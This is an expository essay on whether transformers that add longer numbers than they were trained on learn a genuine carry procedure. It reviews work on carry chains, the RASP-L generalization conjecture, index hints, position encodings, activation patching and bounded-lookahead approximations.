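# Do transformers that add longer numbers than they were trained on carry out a true carry algorithm?

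## Addition, carries and the parts of a transformer that matter

Most people learn at school to add whole numbers by column addition. They line up two numbers, add the digits in each column from right to left, and carry a 1 into the next column whenever a total reaches 10. The same rules work for numbers of any length.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current large language models, learns addition from examples rather than from programmed rules. Researchers give it many sums with their answers, and an optimiser adjusts its weights (the stored numbers that determine what it computes) until its outputs match those answers. Some transformers trained only on short sums still add longer numbers correctly, which researchers call length generalization. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) treat this kind of success, such as adding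 20-digit numbers after training on 10-digit ones, as an indication that a model has learned the correct underlying algorithm.

Passing a test on longer numbers may be only weak evidence that a transformer uses a true carry algorithm, because it could also pass with a computation that gets most carries right but misses a rare kind. How rare that kind is, and what it would take to rule out such a computation, depend on the arithmetic of carrying.

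### The carry as a recurrence

Number the columns from the right, with 0 for the units. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in column i, and cᵢ the carry that enters the column. Nothing enters the units column, so c₀ = 0. Two rules then fix the whole answer:

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

answer digit in column i = the last digit of aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

The carry never exceeds 1, because the largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Each carry depends on the one before it, so the rule for carries is a recurrence. Computing an answer digit therefore requires only the two digits in its column and the incoming carry, which is a single bit, but that carry can depend on every column to the right.

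Whether a column sends a carry to the next depends on its pair sum, the sum of its two digits before any incoming carry is added. A column with a pair sum of 8 or less never sends a carry, because an incoming 1 brings the total to at most 9. A column with a pair sum of 10 or more always sends one, and a column with a pair sum of 9 sends one only if it receives one. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of random digits, 45 sum to 8 or less (one way to make 0, two ways to make 1, and so on up to nine ways to make 8), 10 sum to 9, and the remaining 45 sum to 10 or more.

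A carry chain is a run of columns whose pair sums are all 9, so that a carry entering at the low end travels through every one of them. The sum 381 + 619 has a chain of two, with a column beneath it that sets the carry off:

| Column | Digits | Pair sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 + 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 + 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
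| Hundreds | 3 + 6 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In 381 + 619, the last carry becomes the leading digit, and the answer is 1000. If 619 is changed to 618, the units digits add up to 9, no carry starts, and all three columns give 9. Changing the lowest digit by one therefore changes every digit of the answer, including the leading one. Zhou and colleagues use 381 + 619 as their three-digit example of a "hard carry", a sum with the longest carry chain its length allows. A hard-carry test is made up of such sums.

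In 555 + 448, the units give 5 + 8 = 13, so the answer digit is 3 and 1 carries to the tens. The tens give 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries to the hundreds. The hundreds also give 10, and the answer is 1003. With 444 in place of 448, the units add to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 999. With 446, the units add to 11, which still creates a carry, and the answer is 1001.

A small transformer from earlier work got that last sum wrong in a revealing way. As Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, recount, the one-layer model answered 0901. The carry from the units did reach the tens, where it turned the 9 into a 0. It then vanished, because the model worked out for each column only whether the two digits alone reach 10, and 5 + 4 does not. The slip is an easy one to make. Zhou and colleagues print a short Python listing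 of schoolbook addition in which the next carry depends on the pair sum without the incoming carry, and on 381 + 619 that listing would return 900. (The listing serves only to show which ordinary programming steps are forbidden in RASP-L, their small language for programs a transformer can learn easily. Their RASP-L programs for addition treat a pair sum of 9 correctly.)

Random sums seldom expose this sort of mistake. The carries in a sum of random digits form a Markov chain, a process in which each value depends only on the one just before it; *Carries, shuffling, and symmetric functions* (2009) credits the analysis to Holte. When two decimal numbers are added, a column produces a carry 45% of the time if it receives none and 55% of the time if it receives one, so its carry has only a slight influence on the next column's and almost none on those several places up. *Carry Propagation in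 Multiplication by Constants* (2008) gives the chance of a k-column carry chain at a given place in binary as 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, counting the column that creates the carry, which is one in sixteen for three columns. The same count in decimal gives 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ⁻¹, or 0.45% for a three-column chain like the one in 381 + 619, so random decimal sums are less likely than binary ones to expose a model that handles long carries badly.

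### How a transformer writes a sum

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues and of Quirke and colleagues, each digit is a separate token. The model generates one token at a time. It processes the whole sequence so far, assigns a probability to each possible next token, appends the most probable one, and repeats this with the longer sequence. The answer digits it has already generated therefore serve as input for later digits.

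A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to the list at every position. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query computed at the current position with keys computed at each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and retrieves a weighted average of what those positions hold. Between rounds of attention, neurons transform the list at each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, at six in the addition experiments of Zhou and colleagues and two or three in most models of Quirke and colleagues. The recurrence above takes one step per column, so a single pass that handles one column per layer cannot complete it when the numbers being added have more columns than the model has layers.

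Attention also needs information about each token's position, which position encodings supply. For example, learned encodings use a trained list of numbers for each position, and rotary encodings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. Longer numbers put digits at positions, and at distances from one another, that may not have occurred in training. Zhou and colleagues shift their training examples at random along the input window so that every learned position gets some training.

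The encodings most directly affect operand lookup, which means finding the two digits in the column the model is currently answering. Index hints make this easier by placing marker tokens beside the digits, with the same marker for digits in the same column. With hints, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7. To answer the column marked b, the model only has to find the two other places where b occurs, without counting positions.

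Researchers also choose the order in which the model writes the answer's digits. Forward order starts with the most significant digit, as in printed numbers, and reversed order starts with the units, as people do when they calculate. With hints, the answer to 54 + 37 is a9b1 in forward order and b1a9 in reversed order. The choice matters for 381 + 619, because in forward order the model must write the leading 1 before any other digit. The usual score is exact match, the share of sums in which every digit of the answer is right, so a fifty-digit answer with one wrong digit counts as a failure.

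To find out how a model reaches its answers, researchers look for a circuit, a set of attention heads and neurons that together perform one computation. They can test what a part of the model contributes by ablation, which sets the part's output to zero or to its average. Activation patching is a more selective method, in which researchers save an internal value from a run on one input and write it into a run on a different input.

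Addition allows precise predictions of this kind. If a location in a model seems to hold the carry out of the units column, researchers can save its value during 555 + 448, where the carry is 1, and insert it during 555 + 444, where the carry is 0. If the location holds only the carry, the answer should change from 999 to 1009. The units digit stays at 9 because 5 + 4 has not changed, while the extra carry turns the tens and hundreds digits to 0 and puts a 1 in the thousands place. An answer of 1003 would mean that the inserted value also contained the units digit. If the answer stays at 999, the inserted value made no difference.

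*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several limits on what patching can show. Copying a value from a run with the right behaviour into one without it tests whether the value is sufficient to restore that behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the value is necessary, and the two tests can give different results. Some models also have backup heads that become active when another head stops working, so a part may matter even though removing it does little. Quirke and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in how their models deliver the carry. Most important for longer numbers, patching results apply only to the range of inputs the researcher used. A researcher who finds a carry circuit in six-digit sums has to repeat the experiment at twenty digits before drawing conclusions about sums of that length.

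### What "a true carry algorithm" could mean

People who say that a model has learned the true algorithm may mean any of three things: that its answers are right on every input, at least within some stated range of lengths; that it holds an internal value that acts as the carry; or that the same weights compute that value at every length. People discussing arithmetic in transformers easily switch between these claims, but each needs different evidence.

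A model can add correctly without carrying internally. A table with 10,000 entries, for example, can answer every addition of two numbers between 0 and 99. For longer numbers, such a table soon becomes too large. Quirke and colleagues point out that five-digit addition has ten billion possible questions, while their models have about ten million parameters, so the models must compute the answers. But a model could compute the same answer in several ways. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers GPT-2 small, an early language model, adding three numbers X, Y and Z. At some stage the model might hold X + Y with Z still to add, or X + Z, or Y + Z, or the complete sum. All of these lead to the same output, so correct answers alone can't show which one the model uses.

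Showing that a model carries internally therefore requires evidence from inside the model. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a value from the model's internal state. But a probe can succeed on information that has no effect on the output, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They instead state the supposed algorithm explicitly and check that swapping an internal value between runs has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. If a network adds 1, 2 and 3 by first computing 1 + 2, then replacing that partial sum with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the match has to hold for every pair of inputs. By this standard, an internal value acts as the carry if changing it changes the answer exactly as changing the carry in the algorithm would.

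This standard is still too loose unless it limits how the researcher translates network states into the algorithm's values. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, even models with random weights, which had learned nothing, perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task. So the claim that a model "holds a carry" is meaningful only with some restriction on the translation, such as requiring the carry to correspond to a single direction in the model's internal space.

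A model can meet all of this and still lack a computation that works at every length. For example, a hypothetical adder with a lookahead of two inspects only the two nearest lower columns to decide whether a carry arrives. It decides the carry from the nearer column unless that column's pair sum is 9, in which case it uses the next column down. If both pair sums are 9, it sets the carry to 0. This adder is always right on two-digit numbers, because no carry can come from below the units, and it has an internal carry that would pass the patching test. On three-digit numbers it is wrong only when the top two pair sums are 9 and the units column creates a carry, which happens in 0.45% of random sums, so its exact match is 99.55%. On random twenty-digit sums, its exact match is about 92% by simple counting, and a third column of lookahead would raise that to about 99%. But both versions would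 score zero on a twenty-digit hard-carry test.

A bounded approximation is a computation that gives the right carry only up to some number length or chain length. The adder is one example, and its bound is on chain length. A circuit tied to particular places in the input can have a bound on number length instead. Quirke and colleagues trained separate models for different digit lengths, from 5 to 15, and the circuit parts they identified sit at specific token positions. They have good causal evidence that several of these models compute carries internally at the lengths they were trained on. That evidence does not show that the six-digit model's weights would compute a carry in the seventh column.

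A length-independent procedure, by contrast, is a single fixed computation that gives the right carry however long the numbers or the carry chain. The idea makes sense for a transformer because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, one setting of the weights (leaving position encodings aside) already defines a function on sequences of any length. They call a solution "uniform", a term from complexity theory, if the same weights work for all lengths, and "non-uniform" if each length needs its own weights. They expect even trained models with uniform solutions to do somewhat worse on longer inputs, probably because of imperfect optimisation and limited numerical precision. A model that gets a few long sums wrong may therefore still be using a length-independent procedure, with some noise. Even a model with a perfect carry rule can get sums wrong if it applies the rule to digits from the wrong column.

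The procedure also need not be the schoolbook one. Quirke and colleagues describe an exact method that begins at the most significant digit. It labels each column 0 if the pair of digits sums to 8 or less, 1 if the sum is 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if it is 9. (In the units column a 9 is labelled 0, because no carry can come in.) To combine two neighbouring labels, the method keeps the higher column's label unless it is U, in which case it takes the lower column's. For 555 + 448 the labels are U, U and 1. The first two combine to U, which combines with the 1 to give 1, so the leading digit of the answer is 1. For 555 + 444 the units label is 0, and the same steps give 0.

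This rule gives the same result however one groups the labels, as long as they stay in order. One can therefore combine neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and settle a sixteen-column carry in four rounds instead of the schoolbook method's sixteen steps. Hardware designers have long used this idea to build fast adders. A transformer using this method would show no carry moving up one column at a time, so an investigator who looked only for that could miss a valid procedure. The method is length-independent if the trained weights keep combining labels for as many columns as the sum has, and bounded if they stop at the number of columns that training required.

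## The case that extrapolating models have learned the procedure

A transformer applies the same weights to inputs of every length, so a model trained on 40-digit sums needs no further training to add 100-digit numbers if the rule it learned does not depend on length. But many rules fit short sums, including approximations that work only up to some length, so defenders of this view have to explain why training would produce the general rule. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the general rule is often the easiest for a transformer to represent, and that rules that are easy to represent are also easy to learn.

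The simplest example is counting. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then an end marker. The same rule works for every length: start with the first number, keep adding one, and stop at the second. Models trained on sequences of 60 or more numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150, the longest length tested.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models followed the rule of adding one to the latest number, whatever came before it. They gave the models random sequences that no correct count would contain, and the models nearly always applied the rule, both inside and beyond their training lengths. Models that extrapolated poorly tended to stop too early by writing the end marker too soon. These tests looked only at behaviour, but they are better evidence of a rule than ordinary accuracy, because random sequences contain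 few of the familiar training patterns that a model could rely on instead.

### The RASP-Generalization Conjecture

The RASP-Generalization Conjecture builds on this idea. It predicts that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect on its training distribution will probably handle longer inputs if three conditions hold. Realizability requires that a single transformer can compute the correct next token at every input length. Simplicity requires that this computation can be written as a RASP-L program. Diversity requires training data varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits the training inputs but fails elsewhere. For addition, diversity is the hardest condition to meet, because a program that ignores long carry chains gets almost all random sums right.

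Zhou and colleagues also offer a "toy model" of why the conjecture might be true, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. If that program works at every length, the transformer will too.

The shortest program can be more general than the training data require. In one experiment, a model had to answer 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the model could have ignored them. Zhou and colleagues then tested it on inputs whose only 0 was among those five, and it answered every one correctly. Under a rival theory, training finds the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, so the model should have ignored the last five bits. In RASP-L, however, searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line, and searching only the first fifteen bits would take more than one.

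The same reasoning suggests that a rule for adding any column could be shorter than a rule that works only for the first forty. Zhou and colleagues use this idea to interpret an earlier result on three-digit addition. Lee and colleagues trained a model on sums without the digit 5 in the leading place, and it still generalised surprisingly well to sums with a leading 5. That would make sense if the model applied the same program to all three columns.

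### What RASP-L forbids

RASP, the parent language, has operations that mirror the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation applies a function separately at each position, as the neurons do. Another selects earlier positions that satisfy some condition and combines their values, as an attention head does. RASP can describe computations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn, so Zhou and colleagues restricted it. (The L stands for "learnable".)

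Neither language allows loops or branches. The ban on loops reflects a transformer's fixed number of layers, but a program can still take one step per generated token if the text so far contains everything the next step needs. Addition in reversed order meets that requirement because the program can recover the carry from the latest answer digit and the input.

RASP-L also forbids arithmetic on positions. A program may check which of two positions comes first, or move to the next or previous one, but it may not add positions together or divide one by two. Zhou and colleagues doubt that position encodings that learned to support such arithmetic on 20 tokens would still support it on 50. Without index hints, the obvious way to add is to use the prompt's length to work out where each operand digit lies, which this rule excludes. With hints, the program only has to match markers. RASP-L places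 similar restrictions on counting earlier tokens, because a program could otherwise work out a token's position by counting all the tokens before it.

All other values must be 8-bit integers. A model can memorise a function of one such value as a table with 256 entries, and no part of the program needs unlimited numerical precision.

Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture by training models on tasks with and without a short RASP-L program:

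| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count between two numbers | Yes | Near perfect at 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a sequence with no repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at 50 after training up to 35 |
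| Copy a sequence of two repeating symbols | No | Failure |
| Decide whether the number of 1s is even (parity) | No | No better than chance at five or more extra tokens |
| Add without index hints | No | No better than chance at five or more extra tokens |

They then changed the format of some tasks to see whether the results would change accordingly. Parity gains a RASP-L program if the model writes a running "even" or "odd" as it passes each 1, with hints to keep its place. In that format, every model trained on sequences of up to 40 bits was perfectly accurate at 50 bits. For the most-frequent-symbol task, they designed intermediate steps that look natural to people but need a more complicated program, and these steps made extrapolation worse. This is good evidence for the conjecture, since one might have expected intermediate steps to help. Addition also fits the conjecture. It has a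 RASP-L program when index hints are added, and models given those hints extrapolated to longer random sums. In reversed order, they also extrapolated to hard-carry sums.

Zhou and colleagues admit that finding the shortest RASP-L program for a training set is probably intractable, so they cannot determine in advance how diverse the data must be. If a model fails on a task that has a short program, a defender of the conjecture can always suppose that a still shorter program fitted the training data. The conjecture is therefore easier to test when it predicts failure.

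### From 40 digits to 100

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a six-layer transformer with 25 million parameters on 30 million random sums of 1 to 40 digits. The best of ten runs scored above 98% exact match on 100-digit sums, which they described as the strongest result then known for text-based transformers on addition. By their comparison, the model reached 2.5 times its training length, while the earlier models of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (a different Zhou) had reached 1.5 times.

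The recipe had four parts, and most of them help the model find digits rather than add them. The model wrote the digits of its answers in reverse order, and both the question and the answer carried index hints. The hints came from an ordered list of 102 symbols, and each training sum used a consecutive stretch starting at a random place in it. The model therefore practised with the whole list even though no training sum had more than 40 digits.

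The other two parts concern position. FIRE, the position encoding, adds a learned amount to each attention score. This amount depends on the distance between two tokens relative to the current token's position in the text, with both passed through a logarithm:

amount added = f( log(c × distance + 1) ÷ log(c × position + 1) )

Here f is a small learned network and c is a learned constant. For early positions, a learned minimum replaces the position. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is, so a 100-digit sum does not push f outside the range of inputs it was built for. The team combined FIRE with randomised positions. During training, they gave each token a random position number from a range longer than any test input, keeping the numbers in order, so no position number was new at test time.

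The most persuasive argument for the procedure view comes from this set-up. When the digits are in reversed order, each step of addition depends on two digits and an incoming carry, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Thirty million sums cover every case many times over. A 100-digit sum contains no new cases, so a model that can find the right digits and read the carry has nothing left to learn about adding. Zhou, Alon and colleagues similarly call the summing step relatively easy, because it has a finite number of possible inputs, and say the main difficulty is identifying the operands.

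An exact match of 98% on 100-digit sums also requires high accuracy per digit, about 99.98% if errors are independent. But that score does not rule out every approximation, because the test sums were random. By simple counting, an adder that looks only four columns ahead would get about 99.6% of random 100-digit sums right. The argument that the models are not such adders relies on the reversed format, in which a model has little need to look ahead, and on hard-carry tests such as those of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues.

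Training on longer sums also improved extrapolation out of proportion to the added length. A model trained on sums of up to 10 digits could not add longer numbers at all. Training on up to 20 digits let a model add numbers of up to 25 digits, training on up to 30 extended this to 45, and training on up to 40 extended it to 100. This is roughly what the conjecture would lead us to expect, because a shortcut has to fit more cases when the training sums have up to 40 digits than when they have up to 10. An approximation that worked for a fixed number of digits beyond its training length would not produce this pattern, but one whose margin grew with training could.

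With reversed answers, the training loss fell abruptly and next-token accuracy jumped, whereas with forward answers both improved gradually. Zhou, Alon and colleagues interpret the jump as a "Eureka moment" in which the transformer learns the right addition algorithm. However, these training curves cover only sums of the trained lengths. A model that suddenly learned which digits to add would show the same jump, whether or not its method worked at 100 digits. All ten runs with FIRE ended with almost no training loss, but they still differed widely on long sums.

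### A finite automaton inside a transformer

Better evidence that a model has learned a procedure would come from inside the model. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for a procedure in the form of a finite automaton in transformers that write out their intermediate results. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Schoolbook carrying is a very small example with two states, "carry" and "no carry", and its input at each step is the sum of the two digits in a column.

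The study used three tasks with 60 states each and did not examine carrying. The easiest task was addition modulo 60, where 50 plus 20 gives 10, as with minutes on a clock. The other two used more complicated rules for combining elements, including one based on rearrangements of five objects. The model read a sequence of inputs, then wrote the state after each one in order. Models trained separately on different sequence lengths, up to 100 inputs, learned all three tasks at those lengths. Transformers of the same size that did not write out the states failed on the longer sequences.

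To check for shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues divided the 60 possible inputs into groups and drew each training sequence from a single group. The model then made no errors on sequences that mixed the groups. A model that had learned only patterns in the inputs should have struggled with these, so this model was probably using the states it had written.

They also used activation patching on the task with five objects and found that neurons, more than attention heads, performed the transitions. In the last layer, they could match 90% of the neurons to particular states. They then compared the neurons that different inputs activated. Two inputs should activate the same neurons if they lead to the same state and different neurons if they don't. The average score was 0.991, where 1 means that this always holds.

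The most telling test altered the states the model had already written. Errors in any state except the latest had almost no effect on the next one. When the latest state was wrong, accuracy fell to 0.017, about chance for 60 states. An automaton behaves the same way, because the latest state is the only part of its history that affects its next step.

All of this evidence comes from lengths inside training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on sequences of up to 20 inputs and tested it on longer ones, its accuracy collapsed:

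| Length of sequence | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates an internal state at every step, scored 1.00 at all of these lengths. So a transformer can acquire what looks like an almost perfect transition table and still fail on sequences three inputs longer than any it was trained on. This counts against the idea that a model that has learned a rule will automatically apply it to longer inputs.

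A defender of that idea could reply that the table is intact and the lookup fails. At step 23 the model has to find the 23rd input, and in this test it had neither index hints nor position encodings to help. (Zhang and colleagues had removed the position encodings because the versions with them extrapolated even less.) The reply is plausible, given how much hints matter when models add numbers. Zhang and colleagues also report that the precision of the active neurons falls on longer sequences and then recovers over the last few steps, which is hard to explain if the table has simply broken. But neither observation shows that the lookup is the cause.

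### From a conjecture to theorems

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task cannot be expressed in it. Later theory mostly uses C-RASP, or Counting RASP, a language by Yang and Chiang. Its programs count how many times a condition has held so far and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can check, for example, whether there have been more a's than b's.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used it to prove a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers transformers that can read n tokens and match the target task on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It then picks the simplest, or very nearly the simplest. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and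 the amount of attention between distant positions.

The theorem states that, for certain tasks, every transformer the learner picks is correct on inputs up to the full length n once n is large enough. These are the tasks that one idealised transformer can perform at all lengths while using position only through a pattern that repeats at regular intervals and through links between tokens within a fixed distance. They include any task with a C-RASP program. The proof uses a bound on complexity that leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms to choose from, and increasingly long inputs eventually rule out the wrong ones.

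Addition does not fit the theorem neatly. Without index hints, an answer digit lies further from its operand digits as the numbers grow, so a direct link between their positions breaks the fixed-distance condition. With hints, each column needs its own marker, but the theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes learning models for C-RASP and an extension, C\*-RASP, that let the vocabulary grow with the inputs. Hinted addition would need a guarantee that allows a growing vocabulary, and a program for the task in C-RASP or C\*-RASP.

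Real training also differs greatly from the idealised learner. The learner matches the target on every short input, which for addition would include every carry chain that fits. By simple counting, however, the longest chain that a carry travels through in 30 million random sums of 1 to 40 digits is likely to be about eight columns. The theorem also guarantees success only "from some n onwards" and does not specify how large n must be.

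Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address that last problem in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. They cite earlier work showing that no general formula can exist for C-RASP as a whole, so they study two restricted versions. One allows only sums of counts with positive coefficients, and the other does not allow counts of counts. For both, they prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the smallest program for the task, improving on the previous doubly exponential bound.

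The proof shows that if two programs give different answers on some input, they also differ on an input with a short compressed description, which can use shorthand such as "a, repeated a thousand times". There are only exponentially many short descriptions. A learner trained on all the corresponding inputs can therefore discard every wrong program up to the given size.

Two tasks illustrate how program size matters. A program that checks whether a text contains more than k a's needs little more than the number k itself, whose length in binary grows with the logarithm of k, so the bound on training examples is only polynomial in k. A program that checks whether the number of a's is even and no more than 2k has to list the cases 0, 2, 4 and so on in these versions of C-RASP, and the bound becomes exponential in k. In experiments, transformers extended well on the first task and poorly on the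 second, even for moderate k. Zetzsche and colleagues present this as an explanation of why transformers fail in practice on some tasks that C-RASP can express. The match is suggestive, but they note that the result is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the second task needs that much data.

Their main analysis does not treat addition, but it supports the expectation that models learn a general rule sooner in a format that allows a short program. It also indicates that repetitive inputs help distinguish one program from another. A long carry chain is such an input, because written as pair sums it is a 10 and then a long run of 9s.

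### Programs in the weights

These theorems concern what an ideal learner would find. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) examines what trained models contain. Its method rewrites a small transformer as an equivalent but enormous RASP-like program. It then removes every part that makes little difference to the output and replaces learned components with simple standard operations where it can. The researchers accept the shortened program if it reproduces all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

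For models that extrapolated, the result was often a short, readable program, such as one that finds the majority symbol, copies a sequence, or tracks open brackets. The method failed to find such a program for models that did not extrapolate. This is the most direct support for the idea that extrapolation is associated with simple programs in the weights, although a 90% match leaves room for rare exceptions, and none of these programs involves a carry.

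Zhou and colleagues call the original conjecture "primarily phenomenological, as opposed to mechanistic". It predicts which tasks a transformer will extend to longer inputs. They do not claim that the trained weights resemble those one would get by compiling the RASP-L program, and they allow that a model may learn a program that comes close to the correct one without matching it.

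## The case that they have learned an approximation

People who doubt that models have learned to carry, even when they can add longer numbers than they were trained on, argue that training on random sums does little to make a model learn the full rule. They also argue that models that perform similarly at the training lengths behave very differently on longer sums.

### A rule that looks a few columns down

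Suppose a forward-order model works like the hypothetical adder with a lookahead of two, but inspects k lower columns instead. If all k pair sums are 9, it assumes that no carry arrives. Hardware engineers build adders like this on purpose, accepting occasional errors in return for speed. *An Accurate and Efficient Method to Calculate the Error Statistics* (2017) works out how often such adders fail, which happens when the whole window merely passes a carry on and one enters from below it. (Researchers have also described a lookahead of one column in pretrained language models.)

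A short calculation gives the rule's score on random sums. A wrong carry requires k pair sums of 9 in a row, with a carry entering the lowest of them. That carry must have started in a column with a pair sum of 10 or more, perhaps with further 9s in between. So the rule gets a sum wrong exactly when some column with a pair sum of 10 or more has at least k 9s directly above it. The chance of this at any given place is 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ, and a 100-digit sum has nearly 100 places where it could happen. If one treats the places as independent, the chance of no error anywhere is about

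exp(−100 × 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ)

The formula also assumes that all the digits are random, that the model always reads the right ones, and that it makes no other mistakes. The same reasoning shows how many sums the rule would get wrong in a training set like that of Zhou, Alon and colleagues:

| Columns inspected (k) | Random 100-digit sums right | Training sums wrong, out of 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16 million |
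| 2 | 64% | 2.4 million |
| 3 | 96% | 240,000 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 22,000 |
| 5 | 99.96% | 2,100 |
| 8 | Almost all | 2 |

A model that inspects only three columns to decide each carry would score 96% on random sums of 100 digits, but zero on a hard-carry test of the same length. Each further column cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, so a model that inspects four would score about 96% on random sums of 1,000 digits. Zhou, Alon and colleagues tested 1,000 sums at each length. A model that inspects five columns would have about a two in three chance of getting all 1,000 of the 100-digit sums right.

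The calculation is a stronger objection to claims about forward-order models than to the reversed-order result, because a reversed-order model has little need to look ahead.

The last column of the table shows how weakly the training data penalises a short lookahead. A three-column rule gets 240,000 training sums wrong, but usually by only one digit each, or roughly one answer digit in 2,500. Training may well remove errors that frequent by adding a fourth column to the lookahead, and then a fifth. With eight columns, the rule gets only about two training sums wrong, which leaves little to push the model further. A nine-column rule and an unlimited one can't be told apart from the training data alone.

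Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that forward-order models behaved as one would expect if they had learned a bounded rule. The models could add longer random sums, but in all 20 runs at each training length, they did not extrapolate at all to 50-digit hard-carry sums. The researchers then changed the training sums by first drawing the length of the carry chain, with every length from zero to the full width of the sum equally likely, and then drawing a random sum containing that chain. Forward-order models trained this way extrapolated even on hard-carry sums. So a transformer could learn a much better rule in forward order, but it had not done so when trained on ordinary random sums.

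Zhou, Alon and colleagues suggested that such careful sampling might be unnecessary, because plain random sampling had worked so well for them. But their test sums were also random, so they could hardly have shown a need for long carry chains in training.

A hard test also has to include carry chains. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested small models on three-digit sums, within their training length, in which every column produces the largest possible carry. The models remained generally accurate. But in the paper's example, 999 + 999, the digits in every column add up to 18, so each column produces a carry regardless of the columns to its right, and a model could get the sum right by using just one column to work out each carry.

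Training on longer chains may not always be necessary. *NCPU* (2026) trained adders on a grid-based network that is not a transformer and applies the same local rule at every place. Adders trained on 2-bit numbers became less accurate as the test numbers grew, but those trained on 3 bits or more got at least 98% of the bits right at every width up to 8. Three bits is the shortest width at which a carry can pass through a middle position, so the training data included the step that longer sums repeat. A transformer has no such local rule built in, so it has to learn both the step and where to apply it.

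### Runs that agree in training and differ beyond it

If training reliably led to the general rule, a model's random initial weights should matter little. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights. After 10,000 steps, all ten had near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy on the trained lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums ranged from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

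They also combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders, giving 15 runs. With the same initial weights, changing the order of the examples could considerably change the result on long sums. Some initial weights did well under most orders, and the team compared these to lucky lottery tickets, but 15 runs are too few to establish that some weights are reliably better. In work on a different kind of generalization, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) recombined the initial weights and data orders of 10 seeds in 90 runs. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its weights did with other orders nor how well its order did with other weights. Success depended on the combination, although some of this could be noise because each combination was run only once.

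The usual remedies did not remove the spread in results. Stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights, made success on long sums only slightly more likely. A model with 268 million parameters did worse at 100 digits than one with 5 million, which reached 80%. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training while accuracy on short ones stayed the same, so the result for a single run depended partly on when training stopped.

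Later experiments found similar variation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 models at each of many sizes on reversed addition with index hints, using sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed the test and one that mostly succeeded. The successful cluster first appeared at three layers or two attention heads per layer, and larger models generally succeeded more often. But a cluster of failures remained even at the largest sizes, which had 12 layers or 12 heads per layer.

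Exact match can exaggerate such a split, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the model's loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly as the model improves. The runs still formed clusters, and the researchers conclude that each model has either learned the skill firmly or not learned it. That fits a difference in kind better than a gradual range of approximations. Still, five digits beyond training is a modest extension, and the test sums were not chosen to include long carries.

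*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models on reversed addition of up to 16 digits together with two helper tasks, "no carry" and "carry only", of up to 32 digits. The helper tasks enabled models to add longer numbers in some of the five runs, but accuracy between 17 and 32 digits varied widely. The data were the same in every run, so the initial weights caused the variation. Beyond 32 digits, accuracy remained low.

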